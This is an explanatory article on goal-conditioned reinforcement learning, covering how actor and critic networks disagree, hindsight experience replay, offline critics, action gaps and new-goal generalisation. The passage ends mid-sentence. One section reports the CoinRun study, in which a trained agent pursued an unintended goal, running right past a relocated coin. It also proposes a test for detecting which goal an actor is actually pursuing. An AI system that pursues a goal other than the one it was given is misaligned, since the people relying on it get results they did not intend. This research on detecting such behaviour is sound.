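# Disagreement between actors and critics in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

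## What are the actor and the critic of a goal-reaching agent?

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal at the start of each attempt, such as a spot in a maze or a target position for a block on a table, and one trained agent should reach many such goals. These agents often have two neural networks, a critic that estimates how well each action leads to the goal and an actor that picks the action. In theory the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest, but in practice it often picks another, which can affect how well the agent reaches goals it never trained on.

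### The decision problem

At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot arm might consist of the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The goal g stays the same for the whole attempt, or episode. *Goal-Conditioned Q-learning as Knowledge Distillation* (Levine and Feizi, 2023) defines the problem so that the goal affects the rewards but not the dynamics. For example, a push to the left moves a block to the left whatever the goal is.

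A goal can be a complete state or only a property of one. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a test that a state passes or fails. In its robot-arm tasks, a state passes if the object is within a small distance of the target, wherever the arm is. The usual reward is sparse. A step earns 0 if it meets the goal and −1 otherwise, so moving closer to the goal earns nothing extra until the agent reaches it.

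The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of present and future rewards. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Three functions describe the agent's behaviour and prospects:

- The policy π(a | s, g) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. If the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, π(s, g) stands for that action.
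- The action value Q(s, a, g) is the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards.
- The state value V(s, g) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the first action too. Under the best possible policy, V(s, g) is the largest Q(s, a, g) over all actions a.

An agent moves left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A step into an end wall leaves it where it is, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal, cell 5. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From cell 4, a step right reaches the goal, so its value is 0. From cell 3, a step right gives a reward of −1 and leads to cell 4, so its value is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Working backwards in this way gives the table of optimal values.

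| Cell | Q for left | Q for right | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.44 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| 2 | −3.44 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| 3 | −2.71 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −1.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Right is the better action everywhere. If the goal is cell 1 instead, the values for cell 3 swap, so left is worth −1 and right −2.71. Some papers use a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. This changes the values but not the order of the actions. From cell 3 with goal 5, for example, right is worth 0.9 and left 0.729.

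### One network for many goals

An agent could learn a separate value function for every goal. In the Horde architecture, which Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2011, a set of these functions learns from one stream of experience, but the agent cannot value a goal outside the set. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed a single network that also takes the goal as an input. This network, called a universal value function approximator (UVFA), computes V(s, g) or Q(s, a, g) for any goal it can take as input.

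Neural networks can apply what they learn about one state to similar states. Schaul and colleagues argue that goals have just as much structure as states, which is a reason to expect sensible values on unseen goals too. In the corridor, moving the goal from cell 5 to cell 4 changes the value of cell 1 from −2.71 to −1.90, and right remains the best action from cells 1, 2 and 3. A network that has learned how value depends on the distance between state and goal can estimate the value of a state-goal pair it was not trained on.

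One of their designs starts from a table with a row for each state, a column for each goal and many empty entries. The method fits a short vector to each row and each column so that the dot product of a row's vector and a column's vector reproduces the known entry where they meet. The same calculation estimates the empty entries. Two networks then learn to compute these vectors, one from a description of the state and the other from a description of the goal, so a goal without its own column also gets a vector. If goals are themselves states, the two networks can share their early layers, so that what is learned about a state also helps when that state is the goal.

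This shows only that a network may generalise to new goals. To do so, the goals must share a structure, the training data must reveal it, and the network must learn it. In the paper's tests, on small grid worlds and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the estimates for new goals were useful but imperfect.

### How the two networks learn

An optimal critic and an optimal actor satisfy two equations, which Levine and Feizi write for all states, actions and goals as

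Q(s, a, g) = E[R(s′, g) + γ Q(s′, π(s′, g), g)]

π(s, g) = argmax over a of Q(s, a, g)

where E is the average over possible next states s′ and R(s′, g) is the reward. The first is a Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. The second defines the actor by means of the critic.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm of 2015 for continuous control, turns each equation into a training loss. It keeps past transitions in a memory, the replay buffer, and draws random batches from it. The critic's loss is the squared error in the Bellman equation:

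L(critic) = E[(Q(s, a, g) − y)²], with y = R(s′, g) + γ Q̄(s′, π̄(s′, g), g)

Q̄ and π̄ are slowly updated copies of the two networks, which keep the target y from jumping about. The actor's loss is the critic's value of the actor's own action, with the sign reversed:

L(actor) = E[−Q(s, π(s, g), g)]

The loss is an average over pairs of state and goal. If the actor could choose its output for each pair independently of the others, the average would be lowest when every term is lowest. The term for a given s and g is lowest when π(s, g) is the action a with the highest Q(s, a, g), so an ideal actor returns the argmax.

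In the corridor, suppose the actor in cell 3, with goal 5, outputs a probability p of going right. Averaged over the two actions, its loss is −[p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−2.71)], or 2.71 − 1.71p. Increasing p lowers the loss, so training pushes p to 1. The actor then always goes right, which is the action the critic rates higher, so the two agree.

The proof assumes that the critic is fixed, that the actor can treat every pair separately, and that training covers all pairs and finds the true minimum. But a real actor is one network with shared weights, so adjusting it for one goal also changes its actions for others.

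The actor also influences the critic, because the target y contains the actor's next action. As Andrychowicz and colleagues describe DDPG, the critic is trained to approximate the value of the actor's current behaviour, which may be far from the best. Suppose the corridor agent starts with an actor that always goes left. With cell 5 as the goal, it never arrives from cell 3, and its return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. A single step right from cell 3 does not help, since the actor would turn back from cell 4, so an accurate critic gives both actions in cell 3 the same value, −10. In cell 4 it gives right a value of 0 and left a value of −10, so the actor's update corrects cell 4 first. Once the actor goes right there, going right from cell 3 is worth −1, and when the critic has learned this, the actor can be corrected in cell 3 too.

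### Why some agents need no actor

An agent with two actions, or twenty, does not need a separate actor. It computes Q for each action and takes the action with the largest value, so its policy follows directly from the critic. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that the network usually outputs the values of all actions in one pass. Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, choose actions this way. Such an agent cannot disagree with its critic, except when it takes random actions to explore.

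This exhaustive comparison is impossible when actions are continuous. The robot arm of Andrychowicz and colleagues takes four numbers per step, three for the movement of the gripper and one for the distance between its fingers. Trying ten settings of each would require 10,000 evaluations of the critic at every step, and the best action could still lie between the settings tried. The simulated robot hand on which Levine and Feizi tested their method has 20-dimensional actions, so ten settings per dimension would require 10²⁰ evaluations. The usual solution is to train a second network, the actor, to predict the argmax. Training computes how a small change in the action would change the critic's value, then adjusts the actor's weights so that its action moves in the direction that increases this value. Jaeger and Geiger note that following the gradient finds a local maximum, which may not be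 the global maximum.

After training, a standard actor-critic agent acts with the actor alone, so designers can give the critic information that the actor lacks. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the velocities of the gripper and the object to their critic but not to the actor, because this made the policy easier to run on a physical robot. Where the best action depended on those velocities, the actor could not learn to match the action its critic rated highest.

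### Hindsight experience replay

Sparse rewards give both networks little to learn from. If an agent never reaches its goal, every transition in its memory has a reward of −1, so the rewards don't distinguish better actions from worse ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a string of n bits, in which each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. With n = 40, there are about a trillion possible strings, so random flipping will almost never reach the goal.

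Their remedy, hindsight experience replay, reuses a failed attempt as a successful attempt at a different goal. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal. It steps right to cell 4, then left to 3, then left again to 2, where time runs out. The algorithm first stores the three transitions with the original goal. It then replaces cell 5 with a goal that the final state satisfies, here cell 2, recalculates the rewards and stores the transitions again.

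| Transition | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, right, 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 4, left, 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3, left, 2 | −1 | 0 |

The states and actions are the same in both versions. Only the goal and the rewards differ.

Training then draws from all six entries. For the last transition with goal 2, the critic's target is 0, so Q(3, left, 2) moves towards 0. The target for the second transition is −1 plus the discounted value of the action the actor chooses in cell 3. Once the actor goes left there, this target settles at −1, and the target for the first transition then settles at −1.9. The actor learns from the same batch of states and goals. For cell 3 with goal 2, the critic's value is now higher for left than for right, so a gradient step on the actor's loss makes left more likely.

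The actor learns from the critic's values rather than by copying the recorded actions, so it drops the opening step to the right, which was a detour on the way to cell 2. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action for a goal reached later in the same trajectory, so its policy would learn the detour too.

In the bit-flipping task, a deep Q-network solved strings of up to 13 bits without hindsight relabelling and up to 50 with it. DDPG alone solved none of the three arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and lifting a box), but with relabelling it solved them all almost perfectly. The best version of relabelling substituted goals reached later in the same episode rather than only the final one.

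The method requires a reward that is a known function of state and goal, so that the algorithm can recalculate it. The learning algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions taken in pursuit of a different goal. Even then, the method can give misleading results when outcomes are random. Suppose a step right from cell 3 reaches cell 4 half the time and otherwise slips back to cell 2. One-step attempts that end in cell 4 get cell 4 as their new goal, and those that end in cell 2 get cell 2, so every relabelled record for goal 4 shows the step succeeding. Levine and Feizi cite earlier work by Schroecker and Isbell that identified this "hindsight bias" in environments with random transitions.

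### Four critics for fixed datasets

Much recent work on goal-reaching agents uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A critic trained this way with the loss above can learn wrong values, because its target may depend on the value of an action that no trajectory contains, and no new experience will correct a bad estimate. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of offline goal-reaching tasks in mazes, robot manipulation and drawing. It compares several methods, including four ways to train a critic.

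Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) trains Q(s, a, g) and V(s, g) together, using only recorded actions. It fits V with a squared error that penalises estimates below the target more than estimates above it, so V approaches the value of the better actions in the data. It fits Q to the reward plus the discounted V of the next state.

GCIVL, the variant without Q, applies the same lopsided error directly to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It cannot distinguish a good action from a lucky outcome, so it overestimates values where transitions are random.

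Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) learns a distance d(s, g), the number of steps from state s to goal g, and sets the value V(s, g) = −d(s, g). Training maximizes the distance between states and goals while keeping each recorded transition about one step long. The network's distances obey the triangle inequality, but the distance from s to g may differ from the distance from g to s.

Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) trains a classifier to distinguish states that came later in a trajectory, after a given state and action, from states drawn at random. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the ideal classifier score equals log Q(s, a, g) plus a term that depends only on the goal. Because that term is the same for every action, it doesn't change how actions rank for a given goal. This Q describes the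 behaviour that produced the data, which mixes attempts at different goals, whereas GCIQL tries to estimate the best achievable value.

The critics in GCIQL and CRL assign values to actions, so either can be used to compare two actions directly. GCIVL and QRL value only states, so comparing two actions with them requires knowing where each action leads. For continuous actions, Park and colleagues give QRL a learned model that predicts the next state. GCIVL instead trains its actor by weighting recorded actions according to how much the state value rose after them, so GCIVL alone can't rank actions that are missing from the data.

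## What counts as disagreement, and what counts as a new goal?

An actor can be compared with its critic at a state s and goal g by checking the actor's action against the critic's preferred action, the one with the highest Q(s, a, g) among the actions considered. A difference between the two may have no effect on the agent's performance, or it may keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. One can count how often the actions differ, compare the values the critic assigns to them, or execute both and compare the results.

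### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the share of state-goal pairs on which the actor's action and the critic's preferred action differ by more than a stated tolerance. The tolerance can be zero when there are a few discrete actions, but it must be positive when actions are continuous. An actor that outputs real numbers almost never matches the critic's preferred action exactly, so with zero tolerance the rate would be close to 100% for any agent.

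A fixed tolerance is harder to meet when a robot's actions contain more numbers. In OGBench's manipulation tasks, Park and colleagues use actions of five numbers: three move the gripper, one turns it and one opens or closes it. Suppose each number runs from −1 to 1, and two actions count as equal if all their numbers match to within 0.1. Two random one-number actions match about 10% of the time, but two random five-number actions match only about once in 110,000 tries. The tolerance is also the same for all five numbers, although a change of 0.1 in the gripper's opening might drop the block while the same change in its rotation has no effect.

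The disagreement rate also depends on how an action is chosen from the actor's distribution. Park and colleagues execute the mean in continuous tasks. In Powderworld, their drawing task with discrete actions, they sample instead, because some randomness keeps the agent from getting stuck. A sampled action can differ from the critic's preferred action even when the actor's most probable action matches it, so a measurement should use the action the agent would execute.

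Near-ties inflate the disagreement rate. On an open grid, if the goal is three cells up and three cells to the right, up and right are equally good first steps. If the actor goes up and the critic values right higher by 0.0001, they disagree, but the agent can reach the goal equally soon either way. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the general pattern. The closer two actions are in value, the more easily an estimate confuses them and the less return the wrong choice loses. A high disagreement rate may therefore consist mostly of harmless cases.

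### The value gap

The value gap is the critic's value for its preferred action minus its value for the actor's action. In the grid example the gap is 0.0001, so this near-tie hardly counts as disagreement.

But both values come from the critic, so the critic's errors affect the gap. Picking the highest of many estimates makes this worse, because it favours actions that the critic overrates. Suppose 100 candidate actions are all equally good, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of the 100 errors is about 0.025 on average, so the preferred action appears about 0.025 better than a typical one, even though they are equally good. With 10,000 candidates, this difference rises to about 0.039. A more thorough search for the best action can therefore increase the value gap even if the actor is no worse.

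### The difference in return

The most direct measure is the true difference in return between the critic's preferred action and the actor's own. To compute it, an experimenter runs the agent twice from the same state s, once starting with each action, and lets the actor choose every later action. The difference is the return from the critic's action minus the return from the actor's, so a positive result means that the critic's action was better.

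Measuring the difference in return between two actions requires a simulator that can restart from any state and, if outcomes are random, many runs. Suppose the true difference is 0.001 and the returns have a standard deviation of 0.02. Reducing the standard error to half the difference takes 3,200 runs of each action for a single state and goal.

The result also depends on what happens after the first action. In the five-cell corridor, the actor that always goes left never gets from cell 3 to cell 5, even if its first step is to the right, so the difference in return between stepping right and stepping left is zero, although right is the correct step. If an optimal policy took over after the first action, the difference would be 1.71.

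Changing one action also reveals little about the effect of repeating the same mistake. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give an example in which an agent can eat cake for an immediate reward, at the risk of falling into a permanently bad state, or abstain. They set the rewards so that eating once and then always abstaining reduces expected return by a small amount ε. Eating at every opportunity reduces it by ε/(1 − γ/2), nearly twice as much when γ is close to 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the same objection to one-step comparisons in general, because they measure the value lost by departing from the best action just once, not the difference in value between two policies. Measuring that difference requires replacing the actor's actions with the critic's preferred ones for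 a whole episode.

### Why distant goals leave small gaps

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. It determines how large the critic's errors can be before it ranks the wrong action highest.

Consider a long corridor with a reward of 1 for being at the goal and 0 elsewhere, discounted so that a state d steps from the goal is worth γ^d. (This adds one factor of γ to the values given earlier for this kind of reward, and doesn't change the order of the actions.) The correct step leads to the goal in d steps, so its value is γ^d. A wrong step has to be undone, which adds two steps, so its value is γ^(d+2). The action gap is

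γ^d − γ^(d+2) = γ^d (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1 − γ² is 0.0199, and γ^d shrinks as the goal gets farther away. Suppose that at every distance the critic underestimates the value of the correct action, right, by 0.005 and overestimates the value of left by 0.005.

| Distance to goal | True Q for right | True Q for left | Action gap | Critic's Q for right | Critic's Q for left | Preferred action |
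|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.019 | 0.946 | 0.937 | right |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0.012 | 0.600 | 0.598 | right |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.053 | left |

At distances up to 68 steps, the critic ranks the correct action higher. From 69 steps on, it ranks the wrong action higher because the action gap is smaller than the sum of the two errors, 0.01. In general, if each estimate is off by at most Λ, the order of two actions can flip only where their true values differ by at most 2Λ.

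Suppose the actor correctly goes right at a distance of 300. The disagreement rate counts this as one disagreement but doesn't show which network is correct. The value gap of 0.009 wrongly suggests that the agent would gain by following the critic. The critic's action would lower the return by 0.001 if the agent moved optimally after the first step. If the critic chose every action, the agent would keep walking away from the goal and lose the entire return of 0.049.

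The outcome depends on the assumption that the error stays fixed. The gap is 2% of the best action's value at every distance, so a critic whose errors shrink in proportion to the values would do no worse on distant goals. The size of the gap also depends on the scale of the critic's output. If contrastive learning recovered these values exactly, the gap in its logarithmic score would be 0.020 at any distance, while the gap for an exact quasimetric critic would be 2 steps. Value gaps from different kinds of critic are therefore not directly comparable, and a constant gap helps only if the errors on that scale don't grow with distance.

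Raising the discount factor helps with distant goals but hurts with near ones. With γ = 0.999, the gap increases to 0.0015 at 300 steps but falls from 0.019 to 0.002 at 5 steps.

Bellemare and colleagues tested whether larger gaps between action values improve an agent's choices. Their agent balanced a simulated bicycle and rode it to a goal a kilometre away, choosing an action every hundredth of a second, so each action made little difference to the outcome. They computed values on a coarse grid of states, once with the standard Bellman update and once with a modified update that lowers the values of inferior actions but keeps the best value at each grid point. The agent learned to balance and reach the goal after fewer rounds of computation with the modified update, while early policies from the standard update circled the goal forever. This supports the idea that small gaps lead to bad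 choices, but the task had only one goal and the values were stored in a table rather than a neural network.

The average loss from flipped preferences depends on how common small gaps are. Suppose the share of states with a gap below t is proportional to t^α. An error of Λ then flips the preferred action in a share of states at most proportional to Λ^α. Each flip causes a loss of at most 2Λ, so the average one-step loss is at most proportional to Λ^(1+α). With α = 1, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for agents that choose among a finite number of actions using a state-value network and a predictive model, and constructs a case in which the exponent cannot be improved.

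Flips can still be harmful, however. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) finds that noise does the most harm where the gap between the actions' values is about as large as the noise, because much larger gaps rarely flip and flipping much smaller ones makes little difference. But a critic's errors also spread from state to state, because its targets contain its own estimates. A much worse action can therefore look best if it leads to a region where the critic overestimates all the values.

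### Four kinds of new goal

"New goal" can mean several things for, say, a robot arm that has learned to push a block to targets inside a square on a table.

- **Between training goals:** the target is inside the square, at a point that training never used.
- **Beyond their range:** the target is outside the square.
- **A new pairing:** training included both this starting position and this target, but never together.
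- **Farther away:** the target takes more steps to reach from the start than any goal in training.

One test can combine several of these. The most studied is the new pairing of a familiar state with a familiar goal, which researchers often call stitching or combinatorial generalisation. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that trains on two recorded paths that cross, then must travel from the start of one to the end of the other. The new route may be longer or shorter than the recorded paths, so the goal in a new pairing is not necessarily farther away. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes new pairings from horizon generalisation, in which an agent trains on nearby goals and faces distant ones.

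Confirming that a pairing of state and goal is new requires checking the data. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) defines a new pairing as a state and a goal that are each common in the data but never occur in the same trajectory. It examines D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets meant to test whether methods can handle such pairings, and finds that the supposedly unseen pairs do occur there.

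In OGBench, each task has five fixed pairs of starting state and goal, and both vary slightly from one test episode to the next. A goal is a complete state, including joint angles, so the exact goal will rarely be in the data even when the agent has often visited that position. In the mazes, though, only the position counts toward success. Beyond the exact state, what is new at test time depends on the task.

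| OGBench tasks | Training data | Test goals | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, "navigate" data | Long trajectories between random places | Places in the same maze | Often only the exact goal; the pairing may occur in the data |
| Mazes, "stitch" data | Trajectories of at most 4 maze cells | Routes that join up to 8 trajectories | The pairing and the distance |
| Button puzzles | Random button presses | Chosen patterns of colours | Combinations of familiar button colours |
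| Powderworld | Random drawings | Orderly, symmetrical drawings | The kind of picture |

In PointMaze, where the agent steers a point through a maze, the stitch trajectories last 200 steps, while the longest task takes at least about 600. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons with two colours each, which gives about 16.8 million possible patterns. Its dataset has 5 million transitions, so it can contain less than a third of these patterns, although it can contain each button in both colours. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the cube, puzzle and Powderworld tasks require generalisation to unseen goals only "to some degree", and that no task tests entirely new objects.

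OGBench therefore has no group of tasks that isolates goals beyond the training range. In 2023, Yang and colleagues built a separate benchmark for unseen goals.

The stitch tasks change the pairing and the distance together, so if the actor and critic disagree more often on the test goals, the cause may be the new pairings or the smaller action gaps at long distances. A fair comparison would match familiar and new pairings by distance and check which states the sample contains. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that many transitions in the original stitch datasets, especially those for PointMaze, record an agent idling at a goal it has already reached, and it uses newly collected data without them. A disagreement rate averaged over the original states would give extra weight to the places where the agent idled.

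A state and a goal that never appear together in any trajectory can still be paired in training, because relabelling can combine a state from one trajectory with a goal from another. If only the critic trains on such a pair, the same goal, tested from that state, is new to the actor but not to the critic.

### The CoinRun agent

An actor and its critic can also generalise differently when the agent receives no goal as input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

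On 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without, the critic's value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was made permeable, the critic's value peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin had been during training. An actor consistent with the critic would have stopped there or come back, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor's behaviour fitted the rule "move right" and the critic's values fitted "be at the wall", but neither fitted "get the coin".

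Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two networks have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different rules from the same experience. But the training method may also contribute. The agent used proximal policy optimisation, which makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than the critic had estimated. Unlike DDPG, it doesn't directly train the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it does less to make the actor match the critic in unfamiliar situations. The critic also estimates values only for states, as in GCIVL and QRL, so one can only infer which action it would rate highest. The result shows that actor and critic can disagree in a new situation, but not how often this happens in agents that receive goals.

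### Testing for the wrong goal

When an agent does receive a goal as input, its critic can also evaluate the actor's behaviour for other goals. This suggests a further test, though not an established one. If the actor's action for goal g isn't the one the critic scores highest for g, one could check whether the critic scores it highest for some other goal g′.

Suppose an agent in a nine-cell corridor was trained on goals in cells 1 to 6 and is now given cell 9 as its goal. The actor goes right in cells 1 to 5 but left in cells 7 and 8. The disagreement rate shows errors in cells 7 and 8. According to the critic, going right from cell 5 is correct for goals 6 to 9, and going left from cell 7 is correct for goals 1 to 6. Only goal 6 fits both, so the actor behaves as if its goal were cell 6, the training goal nearest to cell 9.

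A single action says little, since going right from cell 5 suits four different goals, so the test should cover many states. For each candidate goal g′, it could compute the average value gap

G(g′) = average over s of [max over a of Q(s, a, g′) − Q(s, π(s, g), g′)]

where the actor still receives g but the critic receives g′. A low G(g′) means that the actor's actions would suit g′. But distant goals have small action gaps, so G(g′) would be low for them whatever the actor did. Dividing by the same average for random actions corrects for this. The ratio is 0 if the actor always takes the preferred action for g′, and about 1 if it does no better than chance.

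Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using whole trajectories. In a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal, they compared how well a trajectory fitted the pursuit of some goal with how well it fitted a policy with no goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that got stuck after its starting point had moved. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A goal-conditioned critic would require less computation because it already has a value for every action and every candidate goal.

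The suggested test works only if the critic ranks actions correctly for g′, so training goals are the safest candidates. If one of them fits the actor's actions much better than g does, the actor has probably confused the two goals. If none fits, the actions may be poor for any goal. The critic could instead be at fault, which can be tested by exchanging the roles and checking whether the critic's preferred action for g is the action the actor takes when given g′.

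## How often does the actor miss its critic's best action, and why?

In simulated hopping, walking and running tasks, trained actors choose actions that their critic rates only slightly below its maximum, and closing that gap does not noticeably change the return. Where good actions lie far apart or rewards are rare, an actor can miss a much better action even though its critic rates that action higher. These results come from agents that learned a single task. No published work appears to report how often actors and critics disagree on goals held out of training, or to compare the value gap on training goals with the gap on held-out ones.

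An actor trained only to maximise the critic can still miss the critic's best action for several reasons. One network has to choose actions for every state and goal, gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, the critic can be flat around the actor's action, and the critic's best action may keep changing during training. If the actor must also stay close to a dataset, its loss pulls it away from the critic's maximum.

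### The amortisation gap

Researchers describe training an actor as amortised optimisation, because training the network once avoids a search for the best action at every later decision. The amortisation gap is the value of the action a separate search would find minus the value of the action the network outputs.

The actor can miss the critic's best action even when the actor's loss is at its minimum. Suppose an actor handles three goals, numbered 1, 2 and 3, from the same state. Each action a is a single number, and the critic's value is −(a − a*)², where a* is the best action for the goal. An obstacle in front of goal 2 requires a detour, so a* is 1 for goal 2 and 0 for the other two. If the actor can only compute a straight line in the goal number g, a = u + vg, then the flat line a = 1/3 has the highest average value.

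| Goal | Best action | Actor's action | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The actor misses each goal's best action, yet no other choice of u and v would do better on average. A real network can fit far more complicated patterns than a straight line can, but it also has far more states and goals to fit. A held-out goal contributes nothing to the actor's loss, so training reduces the gap for that goal only if what the network learns about other goals also applies to it.

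Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, estimated the gap for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose actor outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over actions. SAC rewards some randomness, so its actor maximises

J = E[Q(s, a)] − α D(π, uniform)

where D measures how far the policy is from choosing completely at random and α sets the weight of this term. The researchers took 100 states that the agent had visited. In each state they started from the actor's own mean and spread, ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on J and recorded the improvement. They repeated this for five training runs in each of several tasks with simulated robots.

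The improvements were small relative to J itself. In plots of J over two dimensions of the action, the actor's output was generally near the best point, though in some cases it missed. Giving the agent 50 extra gradient steps before every action at test time did not noticeably change its return.

A more accurate search helped during training. Marino and colleagues built an actor that revises its output, usually five times per decision, using the current output and the gradient of J. Its gaps were smaller on average than the standard actor's in every environment, and its returns were as good or better. They argue that such an actor leads the agent to try the actions with the highest estimated values, and the resulting data can correct overestimates. The agent no longer learns at test time, so this correction cannot happen. Five more revisions at that stage reduced the estimated gap again but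 slightly lowered the return on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

Accuracy was probably only part of the revising actor's advantage. The actor can also end up at different peaks on different attempts, which adds variety to the data. A standard actor given a distribution with several peaks caught up on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah.

The revising actor could also adapt to a different critic. On HalfCheetah, the researchers replaced the critic with value estimates that used a learned model of the robot's movement. Without retraining, the actor performed as well as an agent trained with those estimates. A standard actor cannot respond to such a change because it receives no gradient when it acts. The new estimates were for the same task, so the test did not involve a new goal.

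The gap estimates depend on the learned critic, which tends to overestimate action values. The standard and revising agents also have different critics, so their gaps are hard to compare. The states came from the agent's own behaviour on its one task, where the actor had the most practice. The same procedure would work for a goal-conditioned agent if the search held s and g fixed, started from the actor's output, and looked for actions the critic rates higher. The improvement would then be averaged separately over training goals and held-out goals.

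Marino and colleagues started each search at the actor's output because a critic is usually most accurate near the actions the agent takes. A search that starts there finds the nearest local maximum of the critic's value, so the measured gap in value can be almost zero even when an action elsewhere has a much higher value.

### Local peaks in the critic

Suppose that, in some state, the critic's value has peaks of 3 at a = −0.6, 2 at a = 0 and 5 at a = 0.7. An actor that starts at −0.8 climbs by gradient ascent to −0.6 and stops, since any small change from there lowers the value. This leaves a value gap of 2 between the actor's action and the best one.

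*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) describes actors that miss their critic's best action. The actors were trained with TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics and less frequent actor updates. In one task, the agent balances a pendulum, but only certain ranges of force work. A plot of the trained critic's value against the action showed that the actor had settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. In the ordinary version of the task, where every force works, the plot had a single peak and one actor was enough.

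The researchers created many of these peaks on purpose. In their restricted versions of the Hopper and Walker tasks, they chose a set of balls in the action space and replaced any action outside them with zero force. They compare this to the effects of worn hardware. They also expect local peaks when a robot hand manipulates objects, because a small change in movement can decide whether it grasps or drops an object. A larger actor network would not remove the peaks, because they are in the critic's values over actions, which reflect the task.

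Their remedy, called SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. The first climbs Q as usual and proposes an action a₀. The second climbs a modified function

Ψ(s, a) = max{Q(s, a), Q(s, a₀)}

which raises every value below Q(s, a₀) to that level. In the example, a₀ is −0.6 and its value is 3, so the peak of height 2 disappears and the only peak left above the floor is the one at 0.7. The floor itself is flat and gives the second actor no direction, so SAVO trains another network to approximate Ψ smoothly and lets the actor climb that instead. A third actor repeats the procedure with the better of the first two actions. The agent then evaluates all the proposals with the original critic and executes the one with the highest value.

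SAVO never executes an action that the critic values less than the first actor's action, since that action is among the candidates, but it may still miss the highest peak. The paper's main text includes a theorem that SAVO converges to the optimal policy when the state space is small enough for a table, but the proof in the appendix shows only that it converges to some policy, whose actions may be local peaks.

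Across seven tasks with ten training runs each, SAVO with three successive actors outperformed a single TD3 actor, a TD3 actor that compared several actions sampled near its output, and an ensemble of actors. In one comparison on a simulated robot, adding actors raised the return from about 1,100 to 3,500 but also raised the time per decision from 0.06 to 0.12 seconds. On tasks with a single peak, the benefit was negligible.

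In another experiment, Jain and colleagues separated the actor's failure from the critic's by training an agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removing all but the first. Performance fell considerably even though the critic was unchanged, so the remaining actor was missing good actions that the critic could identify. However, that actor had trained on states visited by the full agent, so an actor trained alone might have behaved somewhat differently.

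The evidence comes from single-task agents, although two of the tasks involve reaching a goal. One is a grid world with mines to clear, where the layout changes between episodes but the goal stays in the same place. In the other, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position and angle, and the paper reports learning curves for the task as a whole. Goal-reaching agents could face the same problem whenever a wall stands between them and the goal. They can go around either side but not straight ahead, so an accurate critic's value estimates have two peaks with a dip between them.

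### Doing without the actor

Another way to avoid local peaks is to build a critic whose maximum is easy to compute. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, do this with a method called Q3C. For each state, a network proposes N actions a₁, …, a_N, called control points, and a second network estimates their values Q₁, …, Q_N. The value of any other action is a weighted average of these:

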